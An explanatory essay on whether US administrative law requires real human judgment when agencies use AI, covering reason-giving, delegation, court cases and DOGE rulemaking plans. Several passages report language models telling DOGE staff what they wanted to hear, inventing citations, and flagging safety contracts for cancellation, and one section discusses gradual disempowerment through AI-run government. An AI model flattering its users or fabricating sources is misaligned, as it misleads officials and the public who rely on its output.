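# Legal requirements for human judgment in government agency decisions made with AI

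## What does it mean for the law to require a human decision?

Government agencies decide who receives unemployment benefits, which power projects get a license and what safety standards a carmaker must meet. In many countries the law sets conditions on how they decide. An agency may have to give reasons, the official who holds a power may have to use it personally, and some newer rules require a person to supervise any computer involved. Legislatures and courts shaped most of these conditions for offices staffed by people, but agencies now give some of the same work to artificial intelligence. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 AI uses across the executive branch in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). The older conditions may now limit how far AI can replace officials, and how much they do so depends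 on what they require of the person. An agency has to keep people who know how to examine cases if an official must examine each one, but not if someone only has to sign.

### Agencies, discretion and the courts

An agency is a public body that applies or makes law under powers that a legislature has given it. In the United States, the main statute on agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States" except Congress, the courts and some other bodies.

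Agencies make law through rulemaking, which produces general rules for the future, and apply it through adjudication, which settles particular cases. For example, an agency sets the income limit for food benefits through rulemaking and decides whether a particular family falls under that limit through adjudication. Under the statutory definitions on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, licensing is also adjudication. Adjudication can involve a huge number of cases. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Coglianese (2021) puts disability claims at the Social Security Administration at up to 2.5 million a year.

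Both kinds of work involve discretion, an official's freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. Congress often creates it on purpose by telling an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", two examples given in the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Officials began to lose discretion to computers well before current AI. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described how choices once open to individual civil servants pass to IT systems, work that *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) draws on.

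A person harmed by an agency's decision can often ask a court to review it, though usually only once the decision is final. The court checks whether the agency stayed within its statutory powers, followed the required procedure and acted reasonably, rather than deciding the case afresh. The APA's test of reasonableness is arbitrary-and-capricious review, which the Supreme Court elaborated in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. Judges may not supply their own reasons to justify an agency's decision, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and they usually void the decision or send it back if the agency's explanation is inadequate. They normally look only at the administrative record, the documents before the agency when it decided. A court can therefore examine what the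 agency wrote and filed much more easily than how carefully anyone considered the decision.

### Four duties

People who call for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who has a role in an automated process, tend to conflate four separate duties. Each duty prohibits a different kind of automation.

The duty to give reasons governs what the agency tells the person affected. Under the APA, as published by the National Archives, a federal agency that denies a written application must give prompt notice and, unless the denial is self-explanatory, a "brief statement of the grounds for denial". This duty could stop an agency from using a tool whose results nobody can explain, but it does not obviously stop the agency from having AI write the explanation. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, accepts that some decisions need hardly any explanation, such as a ticket for running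 a red light on camera. But he warns that generative AI is good at imitating the wording of past rulings and may replace humans in justifying decisions.

A separate duty concerns who decides. When a statute gives a power to a minister, a commissioner or a benefits officer, that person or a lawful delegate must exercise it. Software that issued final decisions on its own could break this rule. An official could also break it by merely passing on a choice made by someone without the power, as was alleged in the 2025 grant terminations at the National Endowment for the Humanities. Agencies can still automate the preparation of a decision under this duty, unless courts also examine the official's own thinking. Australian judges did so in *Tickner v Chapman*, which Pasquale discusses. A minister had to consider representations about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held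 sacred, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the material himself, because a summary gave him only "someone else's view" of it.

Some laws require a person to take part in or oversee a decision because a machine is involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, is a well-known example. Such a requirement could prevent an agency from automating a process entirely, from application to outcome. The person involved need not have the legal power to decide, and may only have to monitor the system and be able to stop it.

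Staffing duties concern whom the agency employs. US federal law contains one for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a state-run program that helps people on low incomes buy food. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal office in charge, explains that states must use merit-system employees, meaning staff hired under civil-service rules, to interview applicants and determine eligibility. It had seen systemic failures where states used private contractors and other nonmerit staff for parts of this work. On its face, the rule keeps contractors and software from taking over the interview and the determination. But it regulates hiring, and a properly hired employee may still be unable to work out a benefit without the computer. The rule may also loosen, because the Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose trials in which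 other staff certify applicants.

### One application, two kinds of approval

An invented case shows how an agency can formally meet four legal duties while a machine takes over the work. Ruth Hale cleans offices and applies to her state for food benefits. The income limit for a person living alone is $1,700 a month. Her pay slips for the past month add up to $1,880, including $240 for covering for a sick colleague. The program's rules let the officer leave out pay that is unlikely to recur. State law requires written reasons, a decision by an authorized eligibility officer, human review of any computer recommendation, and merit-system staff for the interview and the decision. The office has an AI system that can help at every step.

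| Step | What the AI system can do | What a person must still do to meet the duties on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Open the file and fill in the form | Nothing |
| Documents | Read the pay slips and compare them with wage records | Nothing |
| Interview | Supply the questions and summarize the answers | Hold the conversation |
| Income | Add up the pay and apply the rule on irregular earnings | Nothing beyond the later approval |
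| Decision | Recommend an outcome | Approve it as the authorized officer |
| Letter | Draft the reasons | Nothing beyond the approval |

Suppose the officer asks only the questions on the screen, none of which concerns extra shifts. The system counts $1,880, recommends denial and drafts a letter stating that Hale's income exceeds the limit. The officer has forty more files that day and approves the denial after half a minute. This is nominal sign-off, meaning approval by a person who has not weighed the case and could not explain the result without the machine. Yet the letter gives a reason, an authorized officer made the decision, a human reviewed the recommendation, and a merit-system employee held the interview. A court might also find nothing wrong, because the figure in the letter matches the pay slips and the file doesn't mention the sick colleague, since nobody asked Hale about extra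 shifts.

Another officer notices that Hale earned far more in one week than in the others, and asks why. She leaves out the $240, arrives at $1,640 and grants the benefit. This is substantive review, which means examination by a person with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. She had a few spare minutes, the pay slips as well as the summary, enough experience to find the odd week suspicious, and the power to overrule the recommendation. If she had examined the case just as carefully and agreed with the recommendation, her letter might have been identical to her colleague's.

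Parts of the table describe existing practice. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists a bot in New Mexico that registers applications from people who already have records in the system, and one in Georgia that prepares recertifications and flags mismatches before a merit worker certifies the household. In Texas, when death records exactly match a one-person household, a bot updates the case and triggers a notice of adverse action. These bots follow fixed rules. States that want to use AI must ask for federal approval first and explain how the tool would affect the duties of merit staff.

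The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that reviews the evidence from an appeal hearing, checks the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. A referee must then sign the ruling. The agency estimated that the human check takes 10 to 30 minutes, while the whole job takes from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the agency's director said these problems had been fixed. The contract required the tool to produce rulings that state workers judged correct 90% of the time. At that rate, referees would need to catch the errors in one draft in ten. Experts whom Pasquale cites say a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a careless approval may be hard to undo.

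### Officials as a brake

In December 2020, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Statement 20 on agencies' use of AI. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021), an article about the Statement in The Regulatory Review by Mark Thomson and John Cooney of the Conference, warns that extensive and careless use of AI could "hollow out agencies' human expertise" and that staff might defer too readily to AI in fields that call for human discretion. The Statement has a section on decisional authority but no definitive test for when an agency has delegated too much to a tool. It leaves each agency to weigh that risk against efficiency and predictability. Thomson and Cooney defended this approach by arguing that more specific advice would soon have become outdated.

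*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of official discretion as part of a larger argument that AI could lead to catastrophe without the sudden seizure of control that many accounts involve. States serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and so must keep them reasonably content. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can listen to them less. A state that ran on AI labor could also become less responsive to its citizens.

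Officials matter here because they apply the law with discretion, and because police and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments still have reasons to replace them with AI, which could lower costs, work faster, give a state an edge over its rivals, and provide a workforce with no power base of its own. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the outward forms of government could survive this change. Politicians would still pass laws and oversight boards would still meet, but they would rely on AI for advice on what to enact and perhaps for the review of other AI.

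If that argument is right, some of the four duties matter more than others. A duty to give reasons does little to slow the process once a machine can write the reasons. Rules about who decides and whom the agency employs keep someone in place who could refuse to carry out an unlawful policy, but the officer who denied Hale's claim in half a minute would let such a policy through just as fast.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) warns that AI systems would not by default resist unlawful orders or expose scandals, as federal employees sometimes do. The paper leaves open when rules requiring a human in the loop secure accountability. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug", but concedes that human-in-the-loop rules could lead to rubber-stamping.

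*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Chinese emperors kept the final say but could not read every document, so power drifted to the people who selected and drafted what reached them. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports went forward. AI summaries put modern officials in a similar position, since approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu's statistics are less persuasive than the history. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, but this could mean either that they had fewer failures or that they hid them.

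Nobody in this debate has measured how much official discretion protects the public today. The case for gradual disempowerment is based on incentives and historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for all assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

### Accuracy and fairness as the purpose

Coglianese argues that administrative law developed to restrain the discretion of officials, who may shirk, stray from their instructions or make mistakes, and that automation can therefore serve the law's own aims. On expertise, he cites the Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm to predict suicide risk because it did better than experienced psychiatrists. On democratic accountability, he argues that an algorithm keeps to an objective that someone has to state precisely, whereas a program run by thousands of officials drifts from its statute.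 He expects that an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by describing in general terms how the system works and showing that it performs at least as well as the existing process.

Much of the argument depends on comparing AI with the existing process. Coglianese and Alicia Lai point out in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) that human officials tire, forget and carry racial and gender biases, and that their reasoning is opaque too. Delay also harms people. In early 2022, the US tax service estimated that it still had to process as many as 35 million returns from the previous year. By this standard, Hale's wrongful denial counts against AI only if officers working without it would have made fewer such mistakes.

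Coglianese thinks an automated state might lack empathy, and he wants people to keep the chance to be heard by a human. But in *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he is wary of a general "right to a human decision" because the law might then accept every flaw of human decision-making to preserve one of its virtues.

Error rates could settle much of this dispute if the duties existed only for accuracy and fairness, but not if officials are also there to refuse orders. Refusals are rare, and they matter most when the people in charge want something unlawful. Coglianese values automated systems because they would carry out the legislature's instructions faithfully. O'Keefe and colleagues fear the same obedience because they expect the president to control the systems. A system that counted Hale's income correctly would apply an unlawful instruction to every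 other claimant just as reliably. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* compares the number and continuity of civil servants to ballast, because a new leader has to change the behavior of many people before an order takes effect. It adds that the change could be instant if AI replaced them.

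## Does the duty to give reasons stop a US agency from letting AI do the reasoning?

Federal agencies in the United States must explain their rules, and language models can write explanations in minutes. A court that reviews a rule under the APA compares the agency's explanation with the evidence and rarely asks who wrote it. An agency is therefore likely to lose if AI drafted a rule badly, but it could well win if the AI's draft was sound, even if no official gave it much thought. Some lawyers believe the APA also requires officials to do part of the reasoning themselves. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided that question for a regulation.

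### What a court looks for

An agency that wants to make a rule usually must publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule with its reasons. Comments can number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, and final rules often run to hundreds of pages, according to Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026). Suppose the Transportation Department asks a language model for a rule that would let railroads inspect the brakes on freight cars half as often. The model writes the rule, the reasons for it and the answers to comments. An official signs the rule after a quick read, and a safety group sues.

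A court would start from *State Farm*. The federal car safety agency had required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, then repealed the requirement before it took effect. It had learned that carmakers planned to rely almost entirely on automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary and capricious, partly because the agency never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court also said that a rule is normally unlawful if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion.

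A language model can commit every one of these faults. It might favor the brake rule because cheaper freight helps exporters, even if the statute allows the agency to consider only safety. It might overlook winter, when brakes fail more often, or cite an accident study for the opposite of what it found. It might make an implausible claim, such as that mechanics who inspect less will inspect better. A tired official could make the same mistakes, and the court would treat them the same way, because using AI is not in itself a fault under *State Farm*.

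The agency's lawyers could not defend the rule in court by replacing the model's argument with a better one. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In that case, the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during the company's reorganization, citing principles it thought courts had established. The Supreme Court found that the courts' decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not consider whether some other reason might.

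An official who signs reasons that she does not understand therefore takes a risk. But an agency that loses over poor reasons can often try again with better ones, and with a language model the second attempt takes little work. After losing in *Chenery*, the Commission reached the same result again, this time citing its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The agency also has to answer significant comments. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule on heating smoked fish against a company that processed whitefish. Commenters had warned that the required heat would make whitefish unsellable, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never answered them. Suppose a mechanic comments that a common valve wears out sooner than the proposed brake rule assumes. The agency may lose in court if the model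 files her letter under general opposition, but if the model finds her point and answers it well, the court will have nothing in the written record to object to.

Officials don't have to read every comment themselves. Agencies frequently hire contractors to read and summarize comments, as Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* There is a limit to how far officials can rely on summaries, but it is unclear. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis quote the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules. The court warned that dependence on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A model that consistently understated objections could produce such a summary, but someone would have to compare it with the comments to detect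 the skew.

A court can also reject a well-supported explanation because it is not the agency's real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Evidence showed that he had decided to add the question much earlier, and that his staff had then prompted the Justice Department to ask for the data. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before the Secretary could have supported his choice, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived". Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* quotes the Court's statement that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

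Under this doctrine, courts come closest to examining what officials actually thought. If the Transportation Department's leaders had promised the railroads fewer inspections and then told the model to find safety reasons, those reasons would be contrived, even if they looked sound. Challengers could prove this with the prompts, which would show whether the decision came before the analysis. But challengers seldom get to see evidence outside the administrative record. The doctrine also fits some uses of AI poorly. If an official asks a model an open question, believes the answer and publishes it, she has given her real reason, even though she didn't work it out herself.

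### Computer models before AI

Agencies relied on computers for policy analysis long before language models, and the courts developed rules for this. A sentence from *Sierra Club v. Costle*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1981, recurs in the current debate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited the sulfur dioxide that new coal-fired power plants could emit. To compare possible limits, it used a computer model of the electricity industry that forecast costs and emissions years ahead.

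The court upheld the EPA's limits. It regarded modeling as useful and often essential, but warned that models are imperfect and open to manipulation. It therefore said the agency should disclose its assumptions and data, let the public comment on them and admit uncertainty. It also insisted that the agency, not the computer, must keep "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision".

The court did not have to say what "responsibility" involves, although the sentence sounds like a ban on letting a machine decide. The EPA's staff had chosen which limits to compare and picked one, and nobody claimed that officials had merely adopted a policy the computer recommended. Ascher and Lewis read the sentence as support for a duty of real human involvement. Coglianese also quotes it in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, but thinks an agency could show that it kept responsibility by proving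 that its tool works.

Later cases require an agency to explain a model's assumptions and methods, know its limits, and give a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges. Ascher and Lewis would apply these requirements to language models, so the Transportation Department would have to explain how it chose the model for the brake rule, what it asked the model, how it checked the answers and why it trusted them. Somebody at the agency would need to know these things, but that person could be a software specialist who knows nothing about brakes.

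*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a student note in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that judges can review machine learning as well as they reviewed older models. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal court examined a forecast of the beluga whale population in Cook Inlet. The forecast had separate terms for growth rates and for deaths from killer whales, so the judge could ask whether each was reasonable. The designers of a machine learning system can describe its training data and error rate but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer, so a judge might end up comparing optimization algorithms instead.

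The note works through three invented rules:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission uses a model to find companies at high risk of breaking its regulations. The model flags many that lend securities for short periods. Staff confirm the pattern from past enforcement cases, and the Commission requires these companies to disclose more.
- The FDA uses a model that has predicted side effects well. It warns that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. Nobody knows why, and past data cannot confirm it. The FDA requires extra tests for such drugs.
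- The Social Security Administration lets a model approve disability claims that are very likely to succeed and move very weak ones to a slow track. In these clear cases the model has been as accurate as human officials.

The Commission's rule raises no new problem, because its staff can explain and defend the pattern without mentioning the model. The other two agencies would have to point to the model's design and test results. The note concludes that this evidence would probably satisfy a court, but that people should still be worried. Amazon spent years on a hiring tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", which its engineers had not intended. A disability model could likewise start to slow-track everyone called Daniel, an error that an official acting in good faith would notice.

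This criticism applies better to predictions than to prose. When a language model drafts the brake rule, a judge can check its written reasons against the accident data, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at each sentence. Jones and Ünel observe that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. The same can be true of an official, and courts have long reviewed officials' written reasons without knowing what the officials were actually thinking.

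### The plans to draft rules with AI

Two Trump administration plans raised this question in practice. In July 2025, the Washington Post published details of a presentation in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE promised to save "93% of Man Hours". People would get 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal, and each comment would get 0.01 seconds, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

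ProPublica revealed the Transportation Department's plan in January 2026, drawing on records and interviews with six department employees. The department writes rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and trains with toxic cargo. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He said that getting a draft rule from Gemini, Google's language model, should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted the department to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

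At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He called most of their explanatory text "word salad". He then had Gemini produce a proposed rule on a topic from the audience, and one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The presenter was not very worried about invented facts, because he expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product". The department had meanwhile lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

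It is unclear what came of either plan. Early in 2026, Ascher and Lewis noted that the White House office that reviews regulations had not received the flood of repeals DOGE had expected. A DOGE associate also built a deregulation tool called SweetREX and pitched it to the housing department, but Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, could not establish whether anyone used it. ProPublica's source said the Transportation Department had drafted one aviation rule with AI, which was still unpublished at the time. As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly traced a published rule to either plan.

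Agencies are still using AI in rulemaking. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyze public comments. An AI-drafted rule could be in force without readers knowing, because a polished explanation doesn't show whether AI wrote it. Ascher urges people who comment on the Transportation Department's proposals to ask whether the department used AI.

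### Must an official do the thinking?

Ascher and Lewis, who work at the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that the APA requires substantive human involvement, partly because language models make errors. The models invent facts, agree too readily with the people who prompt them, and can lose information from long documents, so an agency that approves their work without checking it risks committing the faults listed in *State Farm*. This is a good reason to check the work of an unreliable tool, but it weakens as the tools improve, so it cannot support a lasting duty for humans to reason.

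Ascher and Lewis's other argument would apply even to a perfect model. The APA allows an agency to issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the Supreme Court expects agencies to examine the data. They infer that Congress wanted agencies to think problems through. On this view, an agency that allowed 12 minutes for review would have given up its duty to deliberate, even if the rule turned out well. In the brake example, the official's quick read would be enough to make the rule unlawful.

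The statute's wording permits that reading but does not compel it. The statute requires consideration by the agency, which is an institution, and agencies have always divided the work among staff and contractors. A court could hold that review by software counts as the agency's consideration of a comment. Ascher and Lewis also suggest that a badly prompted model may be unable to change its conclusion, which could violate the rule against officials with an "unalterably closed mind". They say no one has ever met that standard, and the Supreme Court has refused to read a general test of open-mindedness into the APA. They call their analysis provisional, and Ascher describes such arguments as reasonable but untested.

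If they are right, AI would save agencies less work than planned. Ascher thinks officials might have to put in about as much oversight and judgment as in an ordinary rulemaking, in which case an agency writing a rule on brakes, for example, would still need people who understand brakes.

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, expect courts to look much less closely at how agencies use AI. They think judges are unlikely to ask about it unless something outside the rule makes them suspicious. In their view, a rule will probably survive if the agency bases it on evidence, responds to the significant comments and explains it coherently. If the agency doesn't do these things, the rule will fail whether or not AI had a part in it. But learning that a chatbot wrote the agency's reasons could lead a judge who already distrusts them to strike down the rule.

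Much of this is a prediction about how judges will act, so it can be true even if Ascher and Lewis are right about what the law requires. The APA may require officials to think, but courts that see only the finished documents seldom find out whether they did. In the census case, the Court looked past a defensible explanation only after evidence of the Secretary's real motives emerged, which supports the prediction. A leaked schedule allotting 12 minutes of review per rule might also lead a court to look past an agency's explanation.

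Jones and Ünel also give agencies practical advice, but agencies could easily follow some of it in form only. They think an agency is in a stronger position if the AI proposes three standards with the advantages of each, and officials choose one, than if the AI proposes a single standard that officials adopt without further explanation. The choice would show that the agency considered alternatives. But an official can choose from a list of three in half a minute, and the AI can write up the reasons for her choice. Their advice that staff should fully understand their tools is harder to follow in form only, but courts would not normally test whether staff do.

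Coglianese would let agencies rely on AI tools that they have shown to work, and would sometimes require them to. If an AI system demonstrably does a repeatable task better than people do, he thinks a deliberate refusal to use it "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious". He cites no decision that goes that far. If courts agreed with him, the duty to give reasons would lead agencies to move some work from officials to AI. For example, a benefits office that still had people calculate incomes would have to justify their mistakes.

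Coglianese objects to relying on AI for one-off choices. When he asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its air quality standard for ozone, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. No one can measure how often such advice is right, because the EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant. The agency would still have to study the health effects, compare alternatives and forecast the results. As a warning, he describes how DOGE used a language model to find contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs that did not directly support patient care. The model marked contracts for important safety equipment as candidates for cancellation. The tool's developer later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

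This line protects the need for analysis, but it protects the need for human analysts only as long as AI cannot do the analysis. Coglianese objects to a bare answer from a chatbot because, he says, a chatbot predicts plausible words and does not compare the effects of different policies. If an AI system instead gathered the ozone studies, estimated the costs of five possible limits, tested its assumptions and put all of this in the record, the agency would have the kind of analysis he asks for. A judge would review it like any other analysis, and would probably not ask whether an official had understood it.

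Salem would treat AI more strictly than people. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that an agency cannot know which factors a model considered. The agency may have bought the model from a company that keeps the training data secret, and the data may include racist posts from online forums. Salem admits that officials can hide improper motives too. For example, the EPA might quietly consider costs when it sets air quality standards, which the Clean Air Act forbids. Courts deal with such hidden motives by policing the agency's procedures.

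He sees less reason to be so lenient with AI, because agencies can do without it but cannot do without imperfect humans. Officials also take an oath, and whistleblower protections and transparency laws encourage them to be honest. These are good reasons for Congress to restrict AI in rulemaking, but they are less useful to a judge reviewing a well-supported rule with no sign that race or any other forbidden factor affected it.

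### What courts have done

The closest ruling so far is *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), which concerned conditions for grants. Christopher Cooper, a federal trial judge in Washington, decided the case in August 2026. Congress had funded local programs to prevent teenage pregnancy, and the health department had issued a new policy that favored abstinence. Cooper found that the department's grant announcements cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called a hallmark of AI-generated citations. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that, of seven articles, two appeared to be invented and three others were missing from the journals named.

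Cooper held that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious" and blocked it while the case continued. He did not restore the grants the department had already ended, because he doubted he had the power to, K-12 Dive reported. The citations were part of the problem, but he objected mainly that the department had imposed conditions that Congress did not intend and had failed to explain them, according to passages quoted in *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented some of the plaintiffs.

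So the health department got into trouble much as Jones and Ünel would expect. The judge did not have to find out who had used which tool or how long anyone had spent on review, because the errors were visible in the text. The case gives agencies a reason to employ someone who can check whether cited studies exist. But nonexistent articles are about the easiest mistake to find. If the department had chosen seven real studies to suit a decision it had already made, Cooper would have needed expert evidence to see the problem.

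A May 2026 ruling on the National Endowment for the Humanities contains stronger language about AI but has less to do with the APA. DOGE staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* lists a whaling museum's grant among those flagged. The government then ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, according to McMahon (2026) in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

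McMahon, the judge, suspected that ChatGPT had tailored its "rationales" to what the staff wanted. She pointed to the "utter lack of reasoning" in many of them, as quoted in Raw Story's *DOGE's ChatGPT-driven mass grant purge deemed illegal in scathing order*. But she decided the case on other grounds. She found that the government had violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The decision leaves open whether the agency could have relied on well-reasoned answers from ChatGPT.

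A year earlier, courts had faced automated decisions made without individual judgment, in a case that involved no language model. In spring 2025, US immigration authorities ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. They then terminated the records of thousands of students in SEVIS, the system that tracks whether foreign students are in the country lawfully. Many of the matches came from minor offenses or charges that prosecutors had dropped. One such student, whose reckless driving charge had not led to a conviction, had a hearing in Washington. There the court learned that an official had received a list of several hundred names and replied with an instruction to terminate all of their records.

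Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in dozens of them ordered the government to restore the records temporarily. The government began reinstating students in late April. In May, Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, barred it from arresting or detaining affected students anywhere in the country over the terminations while the litigation continued. He found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily and capriciously.

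A person had approved those terminations, but that did not help the government. The students won without a ruling that an official must study each file. Federal regulations say when a foreign student loses lawful status, and a match with a dropped charge is not among the reasons. The error happened because the government did not look at individual cases, but it was an ordinary legal error. A program that checked each match against the regulations would have been much harder to challenge. The students also had support from universities and an urgent reason to sue, while people who lose a small benefit through a similar search may never see a lawyer.

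State benefit programs faced similar disputes earlier, under a different law. The federal APA does not apply to state agencies, but the Constitution forbids them to take away benefits without due process, which generally includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to contest them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after a formula cut their budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. In 2016, a federal judge held that the formula violated due process because it rested on unreliable data and people had no adequate way to challenge the result.

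The same year, Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set hours of home care. Salem recounts that it reduced one amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". A federal court found the state's notices inadequate because they did not properly explain the cuts. In both states, the people affected won the right to reasons they could understand and dispute, but not the right to have an official set the budget or the hours by judgment. Idaho settled its case by agreeing to develop a better way to calculate budgets.

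## Who must make the decision, and is a signature enough?

Congress usually gives a power to a particular official or agency, such as the Secretary of Transportation or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). US courts can strike down a decision if someone else made it, but they look much less closely at what the right official did before signing. An agency would therefore run a legal risk if it let software issue decisions on its own, but it could remove much of that risk by having an official approve the results. In 2026, the judge in the humanities grants case did examine what an official had done before signing and found that he had made none of the decisions, but she had evidence that people who challenge agencies seldom get.

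### Handing a power to outsiders

Courts presume that officials may delegate their powers to subordinates, since the head of a large department cannot decide everything in person, but not to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency may not delegate its decisions to an outside body, public or private, unless Congress has allowed it. The law in that case made established phone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, and the FCC had let state regulators make some of the decisions about which parts competitors needed. An agency remains responsible when its own staff decide, but when outsiders do, "lines of accountability may blur".

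Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice if the agency makes the final decision. The court added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decisions and call them advice. It cited a 1999 case in which the National Park Service let a local council manage a scenic river in Nebraska and kept no real power to review what the council did.

Neither court had to decide whether software can be a delegate. An official who uses a calculator has not delegated anything, and much agency software is a similar tool. For example, when the Texas bot acts on a one-person household because of an exact match in the death records, it applies a rule that somebody chose. A machine learning system is harder to call a tool, because it may apply a standard that nobody at the agency chose. But calling it a delegate might not help a challenger, because an agency that runs its own system could compare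 it to a subordinate and point out that the agency is still responsible for the results.

The doctrine applies more easily to the company that supplies the software than to the software itself. Suppose a contractor runs a system that recommends outcomes on disability claims for the Social Security Administration. The contractor updates the model, and the next day the system recommends 8% more denials. No official chose the stricter standard or knew about it. A court could find that the agency had let an outside company set the standard, and it would not have to decide how the law should classify software. To defend itself, the agency would want to show that its own staff had noticed the change and could have rejected it, which would require staff who understood disability claims.

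The Constitution also limits the delegation of government power to private parties, partly out of concern that they will act in their own interest. In 1935, Congress let the largest coal producers agree with miners' representatives on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), largely because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

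The supplier of an agency's software may compete with the companies the agency regulates, even though the software itself does not. If an association of large railroads had trained the model that wrote the brake rule, small railroads could object that their rivals had set the standard. The Transportation Department would answer that the association had only proposed a rule and that an official had approved it.

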